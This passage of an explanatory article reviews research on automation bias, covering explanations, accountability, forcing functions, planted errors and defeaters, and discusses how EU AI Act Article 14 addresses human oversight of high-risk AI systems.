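An explanation of an AI system's output can reveal a fault, for example by showing that the decision rests on a false assumption about cause and effect. Many developers have hoped that explanations would help people catch more errors. But Peters and Visser observe that researchers often present explanations mainly as a way to win trust, and pay less attention to how they might help people recognise wrong predictions. Peters and Visser also report that studies of how explanations affect trust have had mixed results, ranging from an increase to a decrease.

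Explanations do not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes make them accept more, according to findings cited by Jovchevski and colleagues, including a 2023 study by Vered and others. Wischnewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which people became worse at detecting and correcting a model's mistakes when they could see more of how it worked. The researchers suggested that the extra information had overloaded the participants.

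The explanations that helped were ones people could quickly compare with the evidence, such as the routes drawn on the mazes. Sources also seem to help people tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, judging by the research that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed.

Making checks quicker can help even if people still overtrust the aid. Suppose the invoice aid draws a box around the figure it has read, which shortens a check from 5 minutes to 1. The clerk can now see at once whether the aid has misread the figure, but may not notice that it has boxed the wrong one, so assume the chance of detecting an error falls from 70% to 60%. A check then saves 0.02 × 0.6 × 500 = 6 minutes and takes 1, for a net gain of 5 minutes instead of 2. Checking is worthwhile whenever more than 0.33% of outputs are wrong, so even a clerk who believes the error rate is 1% has reason to check.

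However, a clerk who was already checking every invoice thoroughly would miss more errors with the box than without it. Developers can reduce this problem by also showing what the aid did not use, such as the other totals on the page.

### Answering for the result

People also check more when they expect to have to justify their results. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, published in 2000, in which participants who were accountable for their overall performance or their accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors than those who were accountable for tracking or for nothing. So holding staff accountable for speed, for example, is unlikely to make them check more carefully.

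These participants could have made fewer errors of both kinds by ignoring the aid, rather than by becoming better at telling right outputs from wrong ones. They would then also have lost the benefit of its right outputs. To rule this out, researchers need to report how accountability affects performance when the aid is right.

In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Those with the less reliable aid made more errors, unless the researchers had made them accountable. It is also unclear here whether the accountable students with the less reliable aid checked it more carefully or just paid less attention to it.

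Mosier and colleagues found no significant effect when they imposed accountability on professional pilots. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more, whatever the researchers had told them. Professional pilots may already feel so responsible for a flight that an experimenter can add little. Conscientious pilots may also be more likely both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, without either causing the other.

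Money can also give people a motive to check. Paying for accuracy helped only a little in the experiments on film details, but a bonus combined with immediate feedback helped more in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. People rejected more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, which is unusually clear evidence of a better ability to tell right advice from wrong.

Organisations can also discourage checking. Jovchevski and colleagues point out that some require staff to write a long justification when they depart from a system's recommendation, but not when they follow it. Suppose an employee would lose 20 minutes to an uncaught error, and the form for overriding the system takes 15. Finding an error then saves the employee only 5 minutes, so the form removes three-quarters of the personal benefit of checking. Organisations could avoid this by asking for a reason in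 a random sample of cases, whether or not the employee agreed with the system.

### Deciding before seeing the output

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts people's routine and makes them think at the moment of decision. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes three that Buçinca and others tested earlier. One required people to make their own decision before they saw the AI's recommendation, another made them wait for it, and the third let them choose whether and when to see it. These features reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the ones that worked best.

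When users decide before seeing the aid's answer, it can't influence their own, so they can see where the two disagree. Suppose an aid is right about 90% of yes-or-no cases and a user working alone is right about 80%, with independent errors. In 1,000 cases they will disagree about 260 times, and those disagreements will include about 80 of the aid's 100 errors. A user who checks only the disagreements therefore examines about a quarter of the cases and has a chance to find about four-fifths of the aid's errors.

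The check is essential when the user's first answer differs from the aid's. The aid is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, so a user who always keeps their first answer will be right only 80% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who always follows the aid. Deciding first also means doing every case by hand, which removes much of the reason for having an aid. Deciding first helps less when the user and the aid get the same cases wrong, because they will then agree on the wrong answer.

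Ashktorab and colleagues tested forcing functions with a language model. They asked 34 people to write conversations between employees and a human resources department as possible training data for a chatbot. The model drafted the department's replies, and participants corrected them against a reference document. Some drafts contained hallucinations, false statements that the model had made up.

Each person did eight tasks, some with a forcing function ("Highlighting", "Formulate" or "Read First"). The forcing functions improved the quality of the conversations overall, but did not significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations. They seem to have made people more careful in general without making them much better at catching false statements.

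One reason is that people writing text, unlike people answering a yes-or-no question, don't have to choose between their own answer and the AI's. Participants often wrote a correct reply and then added the AI's to the end, even when the two conflicted. Participants in the "Formulate" group also used more of the AI's text on tasks without the forcing function. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest they did this to make up for their earlier effort. If so, forcing people to think about some outputs may lead them to think less about others.

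### Planted errors

Airports add fictional threats to X-ray images, which gives screeners practice at finding targets they would otherwise rarely see. These images also let the airport tell a screener about a miss straight away and estimate how many threats the screener catches. An organisation could do the same with any decision aid by occasionally planting a wrong output and revealing it afterwards.

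Indirect evidence suggests that this would keep people checking. The students in Bahner's study monitored the system much better after one missed fault. In the Sandia letter searches, people caught a larger share of the false alarms when false alarms made up more of the aid's errors.

Planted errors can also give people a reason to check. For the clerk who would have to do only part of the repair work, a 5-minute check saves only 4.2 minutes on average. If the employer plants an error in one invoice in 50, and a clerk who misses it must spend 100 minutes on retraining, the check saves that clerk about 5.5 minutes on average. It is then worth making, even though the aid is as reliable as before.

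The planted errors have to resemble the real ones. If they are easier to spot, staff will get better at finding planted errors, and the employer will overestimate how many real ones they catch. The planted errors should also include cases where the aid fails to report a problem, since Bahner's results suggest that practice with one kind of failure does little to help people catch another. The employer also has to mix in enough correct outputs, and score how staff respond to them, so that staff can't do well by rejecting everything.

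Little is known about how long the effects of these remedies last. Every experiment that Wischnewski and colleagues reviewed took place online or in a laboratory. A forcing function may make people think during a one-hour session, but after six months they may click through it as easily as they would a request for permission.

### Questions and counter-evidence

Jovchevski and colleagues recommend two tools that make it harder to accept a recommendation without thinking. They have not tested either, and their argument for both is mainly philosophical.

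A reflection machine asks the user questions about the aid's output. A doctor might have to say why the system made its recommendation, what else could explain the symptoms, or whether anything about the patient is unusual. A defeater is a message that gives a reason to doubt the output. An undercutting defeater casts doubt on how the system reached its answer, for instance by warning that a scan is poor quality. A rebutting defeater presents evidence for a different answer. For example, if the system diagnoses condition A, the defeater might show laboratory results that are more typical of condition B.

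Jovchevski and colleagues prefer rebutting defeaters for automation bias because this kind shows the user the contrary evidence. Rebutting defeaters should also be better than general questions at helping people tell wrong recommendations from right ones, provided that they appear mostly when the aid is wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a defeater appears with 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. About 30% of the recommendations with a defeater will be wrong, so they are well worth checking again. If defeaters appear with half of the right recommendations, only about 8% of the recommendations with a defeater will be wrong, and users may start to ignore defeaters, as the baggage screeners ignored alarms. Jovchevski and colleagues acknowledge that too many defeaters could overload people or become a formality.

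People might overtrust reflection machines too. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this risk is smaller because a reflection machine presents questions instead of stating facts. Their argument is only partly convincing. A question like "Have you considered condition B?" still suggests an answer, and a doctor who has dealt with all the machine's questions may assume that nothing else needs attention.

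They also accept that compulsory questions could become a formality. They propose that the machine ask unpredictable follow-up questions based on what the user has written, which a language model could do. But over time, the user and the model may adapt to each other and settle into shallow exchanges. The tools also take time, so they would not have helped a Patriot crew with a minute to decide. Jovchevski and colleagues suggest that armed forces could use them at earlier stages, such as planning.

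### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act addresses automation bias among people who oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output.

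These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier delayed them. The new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, received a 12-month extension to 2 August 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. It also weakens a separate duty on training, so that organisations only have to take measures to help their staff understand AI well enough, rather than ensure that they do.

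Critics doubt that awareness will achieve much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls the law's recognition of human fallibility vague, and notes that the law names no psychological bias except automation bias, although overseers are probably prone to others. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Article 14 does not address the causes of the problem, which include people's limited attention and their tendency to monitor a system less closely the more accurate it is.

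Skitka's lesson on automation bias is close to a test of the awareness requirement, and it reduced only commission errors, in which people follow a wrong recommendation. Awareness may therefore help when a system recommends something, but there is little reason to expect it to help when the system misses a problem.

Article 14 requires more than awareness. A provider could explain a system's limitations, as required, by listing the kinds of cases where it often fails, and could include quotations or confidence scores to help people interpret its output. But the article doesn't set a minimum share of errors that people must catch, so a provider could also try to comply with just a paragraph in the manual.

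The most specific requirement concerns remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Suppose a system scans 100,000 faces, ten of which belong to wanted people, and flags nine of those and 100 others. If one person checks the matches and confirms 20% of the false ones and 90% of the true ones, about 20 innocent people and eight wanted people are still flagged. A second, independent check of the same accuracy reduces those numbers to about four and seven.

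Much of that benefit depends on the two people checking separately. If the second person knows that a colleague has already confirmed the match, and so accepts 70% of the false matches that reach them, 14 innocent people remain instead of four. The rule also does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate, and these are some of the areas where a false match can do the most harm.
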